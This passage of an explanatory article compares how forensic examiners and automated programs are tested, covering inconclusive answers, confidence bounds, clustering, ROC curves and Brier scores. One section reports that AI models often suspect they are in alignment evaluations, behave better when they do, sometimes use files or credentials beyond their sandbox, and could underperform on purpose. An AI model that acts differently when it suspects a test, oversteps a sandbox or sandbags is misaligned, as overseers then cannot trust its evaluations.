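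*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 cases up to mid-2021. In 558 comparisons, the examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations, but 40% of their answers were inconclusive. The laboratory had deliberately made many of the comparisons difficult, so the 40% does not show how often its examiners give inconclusive answers in real cases.

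*Surveying Practicing Firearm Examiners*, by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, found that examiners reported about 20% of their casework conclusions as inconclusive. According to *Rifling Through the Evidence*, an article in the science magazine Undark, the figure has exceeded 50% in studies where examiners knew they were taking part. Perhaps examiners are more cautious when they know someone will mark their answers, but the studies may also have contained harder comparisons.

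*The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (Scurich, Albright and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct comparison, which was possible because three of the eleven Houston examiners had recognised tests. Undark reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realised a case was a test. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" can't make a false identification, so this caution would make the error rate in a study lower than the rate at work.

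Three examiners are too few to show how the profession behaves. The tests they recognised were also not chosen at random, and whatever gave a test away, such as an unusually clean bullet, may also have made the comparison easier or harder. A better experiment would tell a randomly chosen half of the examiners that a case was a test and leave the other half to treat it as real.

Other researchers have also objected to the paper. Max Guyll, a psychologist who has run his own black-box study, told Undark that several problems prevented firm conclusions, but he would not discuss them on the record. The forensic scientist Todd Weller said that the paper quoted his testimony without important context and that one laboratory's tests were not comparable with national studies. Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory and coauthored the paper, agrees that the results may not apply to the roughly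 900 firearms examiners in the country. By March 2026, the journal that published the paper had opened an investigation into concerns about it. By contrast, the neuroscientist Itiel Dror wrote that the Houston data refute the validity of all the black-box studies done so far, but results from three examiners cannot support so broad a claim.

Other fields have better evidence that people behave differently in tests. The US Centers for Disease Control found that most of the medical laboratories in one study had perfect scores on announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on blind ones. Some had given the announced tests to their most experienced staff or repeated the analysis several times. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* found a gap of 24 percentage points between hospital staff's hand-cleaning rates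 under open and secret observation. The gap differed between occupations, so someone relying on open observation could even be wrong about which group washes more. Researchers call such changes the Hawthorne effect, after an American factory, although *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* notes that the term has become vague and that the original studies have been harshly criticized.

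### AI models that suspect a test

A retinal program computes the same score for a photograph in a trial as in a clinic, but language models can respond to signs that a task is artificial. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 mentioned this possibility more often than other recent Claude models did, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs that the model knew about evaluations, according to passages that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the same month.

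The 96% is much higher than the share of tests that Houston's analysts spotted, but the two figures measure different things, because an analyst had to be sure enough to risk a dollar, while the model only had to consider the possibility that it was in a test. The 96% also resembles a sensitivity without a specificity. Testers would need to know how often the model considers the same possibility during real work, because if it does so just as often, this would not make it behave differently in tests.

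If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is hard to interpret. Anthropic gave its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising tests. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its recognition of a test, which suggests that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour.

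Looking only at the scenarios in which the model did not suspect a test would not help much. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 500 scenarios, only 20 would be left. Even if it broke no rules in those 20, its true violation rate when it does not suspect a test could be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would get through 20 scenarios without a violation about 5% of the time. The 20 scenarios might also be unusual in other ways.

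Suspicion of being tested matters less when the test measures ability. A model that detects that it is taking a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems to do well, though it could do badly on purpose.

### Questions the judge has already seen

Developers train language models on collections of text, much of it from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model can then answer a question correctly by reproducing the answer from its training data. Suppose that 200 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training data, and that the model answers all of these correctly but only 70% of the other 800. It will score 76%, although its accuracy on new questions is 70%.

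One way to detect leaked test questions is to write new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using more than a thousand new problems modelled on a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the best models of the time did about as well on both sets. Leaks can therefore inflate scores, but not every score on a public test is inflated. *TheoPhysEval* avoided this risk by using unpublished problems supplied by physicists.

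People can also have seen a test before, like the Houston examiner who recognised a gun from the laboratory's collection. But an examiner can usually say so and skip that test. A leaked question affects every copy of a model, and the developers may not know that it was in the training data.

Some of these threats apply to any judge, and others only to people or only to machines.

| Threat to validity | Whom it affects | Likely effect |
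|---|---|---|
| Closed set of answers | Both | Understates errors |
| Too few kinds of case, such as guns or cameras | Both | Makes the result look more certain than it is |
| Unanswered or rejected cases | Both | Understates errors if the missing cases are harder |
| Recognising the test | People, and AI models that can tell tests from real use | More caution or better behaviour than in ordinary work |
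| Volunteers and strict entry rules | People | Probably understates errors |
| Extra effort or the best staff | People | Understates errors |
| Different rules for the same answer | People | Confuses skill with local practice |
| Leaked questions in training data | Machines | Overstates accuracy on new questions |
| Developer enters only its best version | Machines | Overstates the accuracy of other versions |

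## Turning answers into error rates

The same answers from the same firearms examiners can give a false positive rate of 1%, 1.5% or 35%, depending on how the scorer treats the answer "inconclusive".

Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, report a test that the Ames Laboratory ran on volunteers. The team collected cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols of one model and sent each examiner 15 problems. A problem consisted of three cartridge cases from one pistol and a questioned one. In five of the problems, the same pistol had fired all four, and in the other ten, a different pistol had fired the questioned one. No pistol appeared in two of an examiner's problems, so solving one problem gave no help with another. The researchers asked examiners not to have a colleague check their work, because they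 wanted the error rates of individuals and not of laboratories. The 218 examiners who replied gave these answers:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pistol | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different pistols | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

### What to do with 735 inconclusive answers

All 22 identifications in the bottom row are false positives. The dispute is about the 735 inconclusive answers beside them.

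| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0%, or 1 in 99 |
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5%, or 1 in 66 |
| Count them as errors | (22 + 735) ÷ 2,178 | 34.8%, or about 1 in 3 |

The choice affects the false negative rate much less, because examiners were rarely inconclusive when the same pistol had fired all the samples. That rate is 0.4% under the first two treatments and 1.4% under the last.

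Baldwin and colleagues did not count inconclusive answers as errors. The guidelines of the examiners' professional association allow an inconclusive answer when the marks are too poor for a decision, and the examiners in the study judged 2.3% of the known cartridge cases unsuitable for comparison.

Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, defend the same calculation in a study of handwriting examiners. They deny that it treats inconclusive answers as correct, since they don't include these answers in the rate of correct ones. On this approach, the Ames examiners were wrong about 1% of the different-pistol problems, undecided about 34% and right about 65%. That description is fair if readers get all three figures, but a jury that hears only the 1% may suppose that examiners were right the other 99% of the time.

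PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out of error rates, because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from an examiner who reached a conclusion. It imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. Reporting its error rate as 1% would be misleading, since every conclusion it reached was wrong. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) makes the same objection to the handwriting study, where leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%.

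PCAST's example shows that a low false positive rate isn't enough to make a method useful, but that isn't a reason to leave out inconclusive answers. A juror who hears "identification" needs to know how much more often examiners say this when the same gun fired both cartridge cases than when different guns did. In the Ames study, they said it in 98.6% of same-pistol problems and 1.0% of different-pistol problems, a ratio of about 98. The 735 inconclusive answers to different-pistol problems belong in this calculation because in each one the examiner could have made a false identification but didn't. Leaving them out, along with the 11 from same-pistol problems, lowers the ratio to about 65.

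Few people would count every inconclusive answer as an error, but several would count some. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews the dispute. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is wrong if the evidence was good enough for a decision, and that a panel of experts or the majority of participants could determine whether it was. Alan Dorfman and Richard Valliant argued that every inconclusive answer must count as a potential error until there is an objective way to tell whether it is one.

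The Ames results give them some support. On the different-pistol problems, 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive" and 45 always did. The researchers had given everyone similar cartridge cases, so the quality of the marks can't explain this difference. Some participants said that their agencies' rules restricted their answers, and others said that they could not eliminate a pistol when all the guns and ammunition were of the same type. The professional association also accepts that an inconclusive answer can be inappropriate. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a commercial proficiency test in which almost half the answers were inconclusive. A committee of the association told laboratories to decide whether such answers were appropriate, but did not explain how.

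Using a majority vote to decide would, like any ground truth based on consensus, penalise examiners who are better than their colleagues. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, avoid judging individual answers and look at the overall pattern. Suppose eight examiners each judge four pairs, and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two examiners gave all of those answers, the examiners are the likely cause. If all eight gave them about the same pair, the pair is. Real results fall in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate

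examiners' share = variance between examiners ÷ (variance between examiners + variance between items),

where the variances measure how much the rate of inconclusive answers differs from one examiner, or one item, to the next. They then count that share of the inconclusive answers as failures. For non-matching pairs in the 2011 fingerprint study, the share was about 16%. For bullets from different guns in the later FBI and Ames study, it was 74% among examiners who made at least some eliminations from fine marks. These figures suggest that firearms examiners differ more in when they are willing to decide, although the choice of test items also affects the result.

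Swofford and colleagues, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, think researchers should stop reducing three possible answers to two error rates. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, so the answer is neither correct nor incorrect, though it can be inappropriate if the examiner broke the method's rules. Swofford's group wants researchers to publish all six counts, as in the Ames table above.

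Any single error rate leaves out some of the information in the six counts. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 33.7% of different-pistol problems but only 1.0% of same-pistol problems. An inconclusive answer was about 33 times as common when the pistols were different, so it is fairly strong evidence that the suspect's gun did not fire the cartridge. Luby and Kadane cite research suggesting that prosecutors may use inconclusive results as evidence of guilt, which would be backwards on the Ames figures. In the 2011 fingerprint study, by contrast, examiners failed to reach a conclusion 2.2 times as often when the prints came from the same finger as when they didn't. Interpreting an inconclusive answer therefore requires knowing how often examiners in that field give it when the samples share a source and when they don't. The same applies to a retinal program that rejects some photographs,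 so its table also needs a third column, for rejections.

### How large the true error rate could be

PCAST recommended that courts hear two figures from the Ames study, 1 in 66 and 1 in 46. The first is the estimated error rate, based on 22 errors among 1,443 definite answers. By chance, another 1,443 answers from equally good examiners might have contained 15 errors or 30. The second figure, equal to 2.2%, is an upper confidence bound that allows for this variation.

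The bound is the highest true error rate at which a result this good would still occur at least 5% of the time. If the true rate were 2.2%, examiners would make 22 or fewer errors in 1,443 answers about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate they would do so less often. Statisticians conventionally use this 5% cutoff and call the result a 95% bound. If the method's assumptions hold, a bound calculated this way will be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of studies.

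The Washington Post reported only the bound, 1 in 46. In *PCAST's Review of Firearms Identification as Reported in the Press* (2017), the legal scholar David Kaye pointed out that this left out the best estimate, and that the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the bound.

The calculation is simplest when a test produces no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

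upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3 ÷ n.

Testing 100 cases without an error supports a claim that the error rate is below about 3%. With only 25 cases, the bound is about 1 in 9, so the method could still be very poor. A tester needs 299 cases without an error to support a rate below 1%, and almost 30,000 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If there is a single error, these numbers rise to about 475 and 47,500. For a false positive rate, only truly negative cases count towards the total.

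One examiner could hardly supply that many. Scurich and colleagues cite a figure of more than 142,000 firearm and toolmark examinations in American laboratories in 2014. Divided among the country's roughly 900 firearms examiners, that is about 160 each. If every one of those examinations had been a test with different guns, and the examiner had made no false identifications, a full year's work would support only a rate below about 2%. Reaching 30,000 would take nearly 190 years. (An examination can include several comparisons, so a dedicated test could go faster, but not fast enough.)

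A program that made one comparison a second would finish 30,000 in under nine hours. In a year it could make over 31 million, enough to support a claim that its error rate is below 1 in 10 million if it made no mistakes and the comparisons were independent. PCAST saw it as an advantage of automated methods that their error rates could be estimated from millions of comparisons.

As in tests of people, though, comparisons that reused a few guns would not be independent. PCAST described an encouraging early study in which a program compared every pair among 90 cartridge cases from ten pistol slides (the part of a pistol that leaves marks on the back of the case). The cases form 4,005 pairs, but the slides form only 45. Testing 30,000 pairs with no gun in common would require 60,000 guns.

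### Many answers from few examiners

Answers from the same examiner are related in a similar way. Five of the 218 Ames examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Together, those five judged 50 different-pistol problems and got about 40% of them wrong. The other 213 made two false identifications in more than 2,100 answers, a rate of about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the study's 1% average.

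This clustering makes the average less certain. If the answers were independent, 22 errors in 2,178 answers would give a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%. But the result depended heavily on how many error-prone examiners volunteered, and another 218 people might have included one such examiner or ten. Baldwin and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which gives each examiner a separate error rate and estimates how widely those rates vary. Their interval was 0.36% to 2.26%, about twice as wide. PCAST mentioned the five examiners, but it calculated its bound of 1 in 46 with a method that treats the answers as independent. Allowing for the clustering would have raised that bound.

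A common approximation shows how much information clustering can remove. If each examiner gives m answers, then

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how alike one examiner's results are, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. Suppose ten examiners each answer 100 questions and ρ is 0.1. Their 1,000 answers are then worth only about 92 independent ones. Testing 100 examiners on ten questions each would also produce 1,000 answers, but they would be worth about 526. If a laboratory wants to know about one particular examiner, however, it should give that person as many questions as it can.

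Clustering also makes it hard to tell a jury how reliable the testifying examiner is. Kaye noted in *PCAST and the Ames Bullet Cartridge Study* (2016) that PCAST wanted courts to hear the average error rate, but did not explain how to adjust it for an examiner's own test results or for checks by a colleague. If two examiners make mistakes independently, the chance that both wrongly identify the same pair is 1.52% × 1.52%, or about 1 in 4,300. Independence requires that the colleague not know the original conclusion and that no pair be unusually misleading, since such a pair may well mislead both examiners.

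Running a second copy of a program on the same images provides no such check, since it would repeat the first copy's mistakes.

### Comparing one decision with a whole range of cut-offs

Like the retinal networks, many forensic programs produce a score and need a cut-off to turn it into a decision. Song (2018), in *Estimating error rates for firearm evidence*, describes a method whose score is the number of small areas that match in images of two cartridge cases. A tester can try every possible cut-off on the same scores. Here is how an invented program might perform at three of them:

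| Cut-off | Same-gun pairs it calls a match | Different-gun pairs it calls a match |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 2% |
| 60 | 90% | 11% |
| 40 | 96% | 20% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these results for every possible cut-off, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the sensitivity up the side. A program that guesses produces a diagonal line, and a better program's curve passes closer to the top left corner. The area under the curve is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen true match a higher score than a randomly chosen non-match. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking.

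A person who answers only "match" or "no match" gives one point on this graph. Allowing "inconclusive" adds a second, because the examiner then needs two cut-offs, one for identification and one for elimination, as *How to make better forensic decisions* explains. If only identifications count as positive, the Ames examiners had a sensitivity of 98.6% and a false positive rate of 1.0%. Counting inconclusive answers as positive too raises the sensitivity to 99.6% and the false positive rate to 34.8%.

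Asking people for ratings lets a tester calculate error rates at more cut-offs. PCAST described an Australian study in which 37 fingerprint experts rated pairs of prints on a scale from 1 to 12, which would give a tester 11 cut-offs to try. PCAST did not accept it as a validation study, partly because examiners do not use such a scale at work. A tester may therefore have to choose between comparing people with a program more fully and testing them in a way that resembles their ordinary work.

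Averaging people's results can make a program look better than it is. Suppose one examiner performs exactly like the invented program at a cut-off of 80, and another performs like it at a cut-off of 40. Their average sensitivity is 78% and their average false positive rate is 11%. At that false positive rate, the program has a sensitivity of 90%, so it seems to beat the average examiner by 12 percentage points. Yet each examiner is as good as the program, and the two examiners differ only in how cautious they are.

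It is fairer to compare the program with one examiner at a time. The tester sets the program's cut-off to match that examiner's false positive rate, then compares their sensitivities on the same cases. The tester should choose the cut-off using other cases, because picking the one that works best on the test gives the program an advantage no examiner had. If the examiners may answer "inconclusive", the program should be able to decline about as many cases. Comparing areas under curves is less useful for a particular decision, since much of the area may come from cut-offs no laboratory would use. Swofford and colleagues show that two methods can have the same area even when an inconclusive answer suggests a match under one method and a non-match under the other.

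Scores also let researchers estimate error rates without having observed any errors. Song fitted curves to the scores of matching and non-matching pairs and estimated how often each kind would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. The estimated rate can be far below 3 ÷ n, but it then depends on the shape of the curve in a region that may contain no data.

### Scoring probabilities

A judge who gives probabilities needs another kind of score, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong about a single case. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each case, the tester writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts it from the stated probability, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose a grader gives five patients these probabilities of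 having eye disease:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Disease (1) | 0.01 |
| 80% | Disease (1) | 0.04 |
| 60% | No disease (0) | 0.36 |
| 30% | No disease (0) | 0.09 |
| 10% | No disease (0) | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.51, so the Brier score is 0.51 ÷ 5 = 0.102. Someone who knew nothing could score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. If the last patient had had the disease, the grader would have scored 0.262, which is worse.

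Squaring the differences gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A grader who believes that a patient has a 70% chance of disease can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. The score also depends on how common the event is. If 5% of patients have the disease, a grader who answers "5%" for everyone would score 0.0475, which is better than 0.21. People and programs therefore have to forecast the same cases before anyone can compare their scores.

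Programs can usually supply a probability for every case, but forensic examiners seldom do. If half the pairs in the Ames study had come from the same pistol, a pair judged "inconclusive" would have had only about a 3% chance of being one of them, so scoring that answer as 50% would have been far too high.

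## What tests of forensic examiners have found

In May 2004, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, because its examiners had matched his fingerprint to one connected with the Madrid train bombings. Spanish police traced the print to another man. After this mistake, an FBI committee reviewed fingerprint comparison and recommended testing examiners as black boxes. The FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, published the first large test in 2011.

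### Two large fingerprint studies

A print from a crime scene, called a latent print, is often small, smudged or distorted. The examiner decides whether it is good enough to use, then compares it with a clean print from a known finger and answers "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The pairs from different fingers were similar-looking prints found by searching an FBI database of 58 million people.

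The false positive rate was 0.1% and the false negative rate was 7.5%. Only five examiners made a false identification, but 85% wrongly excluded at least one matching pair. Before the results came out, 65% of participants had said they were not aware of having made a wrong exclusion since their training. They may never have found out about such errors, because many laboratories do not check exclusions.

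Neither more experienced examiners nor certified examiners had a significantly lower false negative rate, though certified examiners reached a conclusion more often. The study found too few false positives to compare individual examiners' false positive rates.

By 2021, the FBI's database held about 128 million people. Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022) warned participants that searches might now turn up much closer lookalikes. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports the results, which cover 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. Of these responses, 2,830 were to pairs from the same finger and 11,394 were to pairs from different fingers, according to To and Cuellar's *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (2026).

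| Share of all answers | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger: identification | 32% | 62.6% |
| Same finger: exclusion (error) | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Same finger: no conclusion | 63% | 33.3% |
| Different fingers: identification (error) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Different fingers: exclusion | 71% | 69.8% |
| Different fingers: no conclusion | 29% | 30.1% |

This table counts every answer, including those in which the examiner judged the latent print unusable. The 2011 figure for wrong exclusions is 5.3% on this basis and 7.5% when unusable prints are left out. Some of the 2011 figures are averages across examiners. The fall from 5.3% to 4.2% doesn't show that examiners improved, because the prints were different. The 2011 study deliberately included many poor prints, and its examiners identified only about a third of the matching pairs.

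The false positive rate did not rise enough for the researchers to conclude that the larger database had made false identifications more common. One participant made most of the false identifications, and without that person the rate would have been about 0.1% or lower. But that participant was a practising examiner, and nobody knows how many others are as error-prone.

A smaller study by the Miami-Dade police had a much higher false positive rate of 4.2%. Its researchers thought that 35 of the errors might be clerical, and removing them would lower the rate to 0.7%. PCAST refused to remove them after the fact. That seems right for a test of the whole procedure, since a clerical error can also send the wrong person to prison, but not for a test of how well examiners compare prints. For palm prints, the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* gives a false positive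 rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 9.5%, from a study of 226 examiners.

### Whether a second examiner repeats the mistake

Laboratories often have a second examiner check an identification, which helps only if the second examiner is unlikely to make the same mistake. In the 2011 study, an average of 23 examiners judged each pair, and no two of them made the same false identification. In one case, one examiner declared a match while 24 of the 30 who judged the pair correctly excluded it. No two examiners made the same false identification in the 2025 study either, although about 75 examiners judged each pair of prints from different fingers.

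Different examiners wrongly excluded the same matching pairs more often than chance would predict. In 2011, 15 of 18 examiners excluded one matching pair whose clean print was badly distorted, and none identified it. If wrong exclusions had been equally likely for every matching pair, two examiners would both have excluded the same pair about 0.3% of the time (5.3% × 5.3%). Ulery and colleagues estimated that the actual rate was higher, at 0.85%, because some pairs misled many examiners.

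In the seven-month retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners repeated 30% of their own wrong exclusions, while a different examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%. In the 2025 study, the figure for different examiners was 15%. An independent check by a second examiner would therefore catch most wrong exclusions, and more of them than a recheck by the original examiner would.

A laboratory that accepted only conclusions on which two examiners independently agreed would reject some correct conclusions along with the errors, because a second examiner may disagree with a correct answer. Ulery and colleagues found that other examiners agreed with 85% of the identifications that the first examiner had rated easy or of medium difficulty, but with only 55% of those rated difficult. Nearly all of these identifications were correct. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute the variability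 among examiners to each examiner's implicit threshold for making a decision.

The Mayfield case shows why the results of these studies may not apply to every laboratory. Several FBI examiners agreed on the false match, but those who checked it knew the first examiner's conclusion. The prints were also unusually alike. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, describes a test in which 125 fingerprint agencies judged two pairs of very similar prints from different fingers. The false positive rates were 15.9% for one pair and 28.1% for the other. At the higher rate, a second agency checking independently would repeat a false identification more than a quarter of the time.

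So the finding that nobody repeats a false identification holds for the lookalikes in the two large studies, but not for all lookalikes. Two pairs are too few to give a general error rate, and the people who chose them may have looked for especially misleading ones. But the pairs still show that agreement between examiners is weaker evidence when a database search found the suspect, because the search picks out whoever looks most like the source.

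### Bullets and cartridge cases

The FBI and the Ames Laboratory tested 173 firearms examiners on bullets and cartridge cases from three kinds of pistol. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons*, report these results from the accuracy part of the study:

| | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun: identification | 76.6% | 74.4% |
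| Same gun: inconclusive | 20.5% | 23.9% |
| Same gun: elimination (error) | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Different guns: identification (error) | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Different guns: inconclusive | 65.5% | 50.6% |
| Different guns: elimination | 33.8% | 48.5% |

Examiners declared an identification about 109 times as often for bullets from the same gun as for bullets from different guns. The ratio was about 81 for cartridge cases and roughly 300 in the 2025 fingerprint study. The reliability of these ratios depends on the samples used, and statisticians have criticised the choice of guns and the treatment of missing answers in the FBI and Ames study.

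The examiners were much worse at recognizing that bullets came from different guns than at recognizing that they came from the same gun, and reached the right conclusion about only a third of the bullets from different guns. This was partly due to laboratory policy. Participants also complained that they did not have the gun and didn't know how many shots had been fired between the samples. One was very confident that two samples came from different guns but still hesitated to rule out a match, because the marks a gun leaves can change as it wears.

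Chumbley and colleagues think error rates in casework may be lower, because they chose guns and ammunition that make comparison difficult. As in the fingerprint studies, a few examiners made many of the errors. Thirteen of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 wrong identifications and eliminations, while 139 made no such error on bullets.

The FBI and Ames study used only undamaged samples, but a bullet from a crime scene may be damaged from hitting a wall or a bone. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (2024), tested 49 examiners on 3,156 comparisons that included damaged bullets. Noblis and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the study. In some comparisons the examiner had three test bullets from a known gun, and in others only two bullets of unknown origin, as happens when the police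 have not found a gun.

The older Glock 17s in the study led to many more inconclusive answers because their barrels had rounded spiral grooves, while most pistol barrels have sharp-edged ones. Almost all the wrong exclusions came from comparing a full metal jacket bullet with a hollow-point bullet fired from the same gun. All the false identifications involved bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of grooves.

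For this reason, Hicklin and colleagues advise against summarising their study with one overall rate. Suppose examiners identify 90% of matching bullets from one model of gun but only 30% from another. Their overall rate would be 78% if 80% of the test bullets came from the easier model, but 42% if only 20% did, even though their skill is the same in both tests. A jury could not tell from either rate how well they would do with the gun in the case.

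The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) presents the views of seventeen specialists, most of them firearms examiners, on what the study means for casework. They want anyone who cites its results to state the gun, the ammunition and the condition of the bullets. They also warn against assuming that the results apply to a particular examiner, since two of the 49 participants made more than half of the false identifications. Eighteen participants never excluded a bullet from a gun of the same model, even though their laboratories allowed it.

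No examiner in this study repeated another's false identification. This is weaker evidence than the fingerprint studies provide, because an average of only 2.3 people examined each set of bullets. The working group nevertheless recommends having a second examiner check every conclusion. Only 12% of the participants said their laboratories always required a check by someone who did not know the first examiner's conclusion.

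Examiners can make more errors in casework than these tests suggest. In 2008, the Michigan State Police re-examined 283 randomly selected cases from the Detroit police laboratory and found false identifications or exclusions in 10% of them, and Detroit closed the laboratory. The 10% figure assumes the second team was right, and a case can contain several comparisons, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1% in the studies. But a national study of volunteers could not have revealed how poorly this one laboratory performed.

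### Hair, bitemarks and shoeprints

Examiners who compare hairs under a microscope look at features such as colour, thickness and pigment pattern. In the 2002 FBI study, DNA contradicted 9 of the 80 associations examiners had made, or 11%. The true number of wrong associations may have been higher, because the study used mitochondrial DNA, which unrelated people sometimes share.

The 11% is a share of associations, not a false positive rate, so it depends on how many of the suspects had really left the hair. Examiners had often made much stronger claims to juries. In 2015, the FBI reported that at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed contained erroneous statements by its hair examiners. The review did not measure how often examiners were right, but a measured error rate would have made some of their claims hard to defend.

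Bitemark examiners did even worse. An examiner has to recognise an injury as a human bite before matching it to a suspect's teeth. In a study that PCAST described, 38 certified forensic dentists looked at photographs of 100 injuries and first had to say whether there was enough evidence to decide if each one was a human bite. They all agreed on only four. Disagreement on this scale shows that many of them were wrong or used different standards.

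PCAST concluded that bitemark analysis was far from scientifically valid and thought further research was unlikely to make it valid. NIST later reviewed the field and found no adequate support for its main assumptions, including that skin accurately records the pattern of teeth. The National Academies say use of the method is gradually declining, but courts will still have to deal with it when people challenge old convictions.

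For shoeprints, the problem in 2016 was instead a lack of tests. Examiners can often tell the make and size of a shoe from its print. To say that one particular shoe left the print, they rely on nicks and scratches in the sole, and PCAST found no proper study of how often they get this right. In the shoeprint study published in 2020, one attempt to fill this gap, 70 examiners made 12 comparisons each. The results are useful for seeing how far examiners agree, but the study covers too few shoes for a laboratory to base a reliable error rate on it alone.

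### Programs that search for fingerprints

When the police have a latent print but no suspect, a program compares it with millions of prints and lists the most similar ones. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. NIST tests these programs on prints from known sources. Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* reports results from 2025 on a collection of prints from the FBI. HiSign's program did best, missing 2.1% of true matches when its cut-off allowed a false candidate in 1% of searches, and the next best missed 4.8%.

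HiSign's 2.1% can't be compared with the examiners' false negative rate of 7.5%, nor its 1% with their 0.1% or 0.2%, because the program and the examiners judged different prints. The FBI collection is called the "Solved Dataset", and if its prints come from cases that examiners solved, it leaves out those that were too poor for anyone to identify.

The false positive rates also measure different things. A program that searches a million fingers and returns a false candidate in 1% of searches makes one such error per 100 million comparisons, but most of those comparisons are easy because the prints look nothing alike. The examiners in the FBI studies saw only similar-looking prints that a search had already selected.

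Results from ordinary laboratory work can be much worse than NIST's. CSAFE (2025), a centre for forensic statistics at Iowa State University, describes a study of blind tests in which the laboratory ran latent prints through its search system. The correct source appeared among the top ten candidates 41.7% of the time, while the researchers had expected 53.4% based on the quality of the prints. In NIST's tests, a program from the company ROC put the correct source in its top five in 98.1% of searches. The prints, the databases and probably the programs were different, so this gap doesn't measure how much NIST's tests overstate accuracy, but a laboratory can't assume that NIST's figure applies to its own work. A blind test that follows a print from the search to the examiner's conclusion can also catch failures that separate tests would miss, such as an examiner never being shown the right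 finger.

### Faces

Face comparison allows a fairer test of people against programs, because researchers have given both the same photographs. In a 2018 study, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues used 20 difficult pairs of faces. People rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person, and the programs gave similarity scores. The researchers then measured each person's and program's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing.

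| Judge | Area under the curve (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 93% |
| Face reviewers, who do quicker comparisons at work | 87% |
| "Super-recognisers", people with a natural talent for faces | 83% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 76% |
| Students | 68% |
| Program from 2015 | 68% |
| Program from 2016 | 76% |
| First program from 2017 | 85% |
| Second program from 2017 | 96% |

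In two years, face recognition programs improved from the level of untrained students to slightly above that of the typical specialist. The specialists were clearly better than the students, so face examination is a real skill, but individuals varied widely within every group, and some students beat some examiners.

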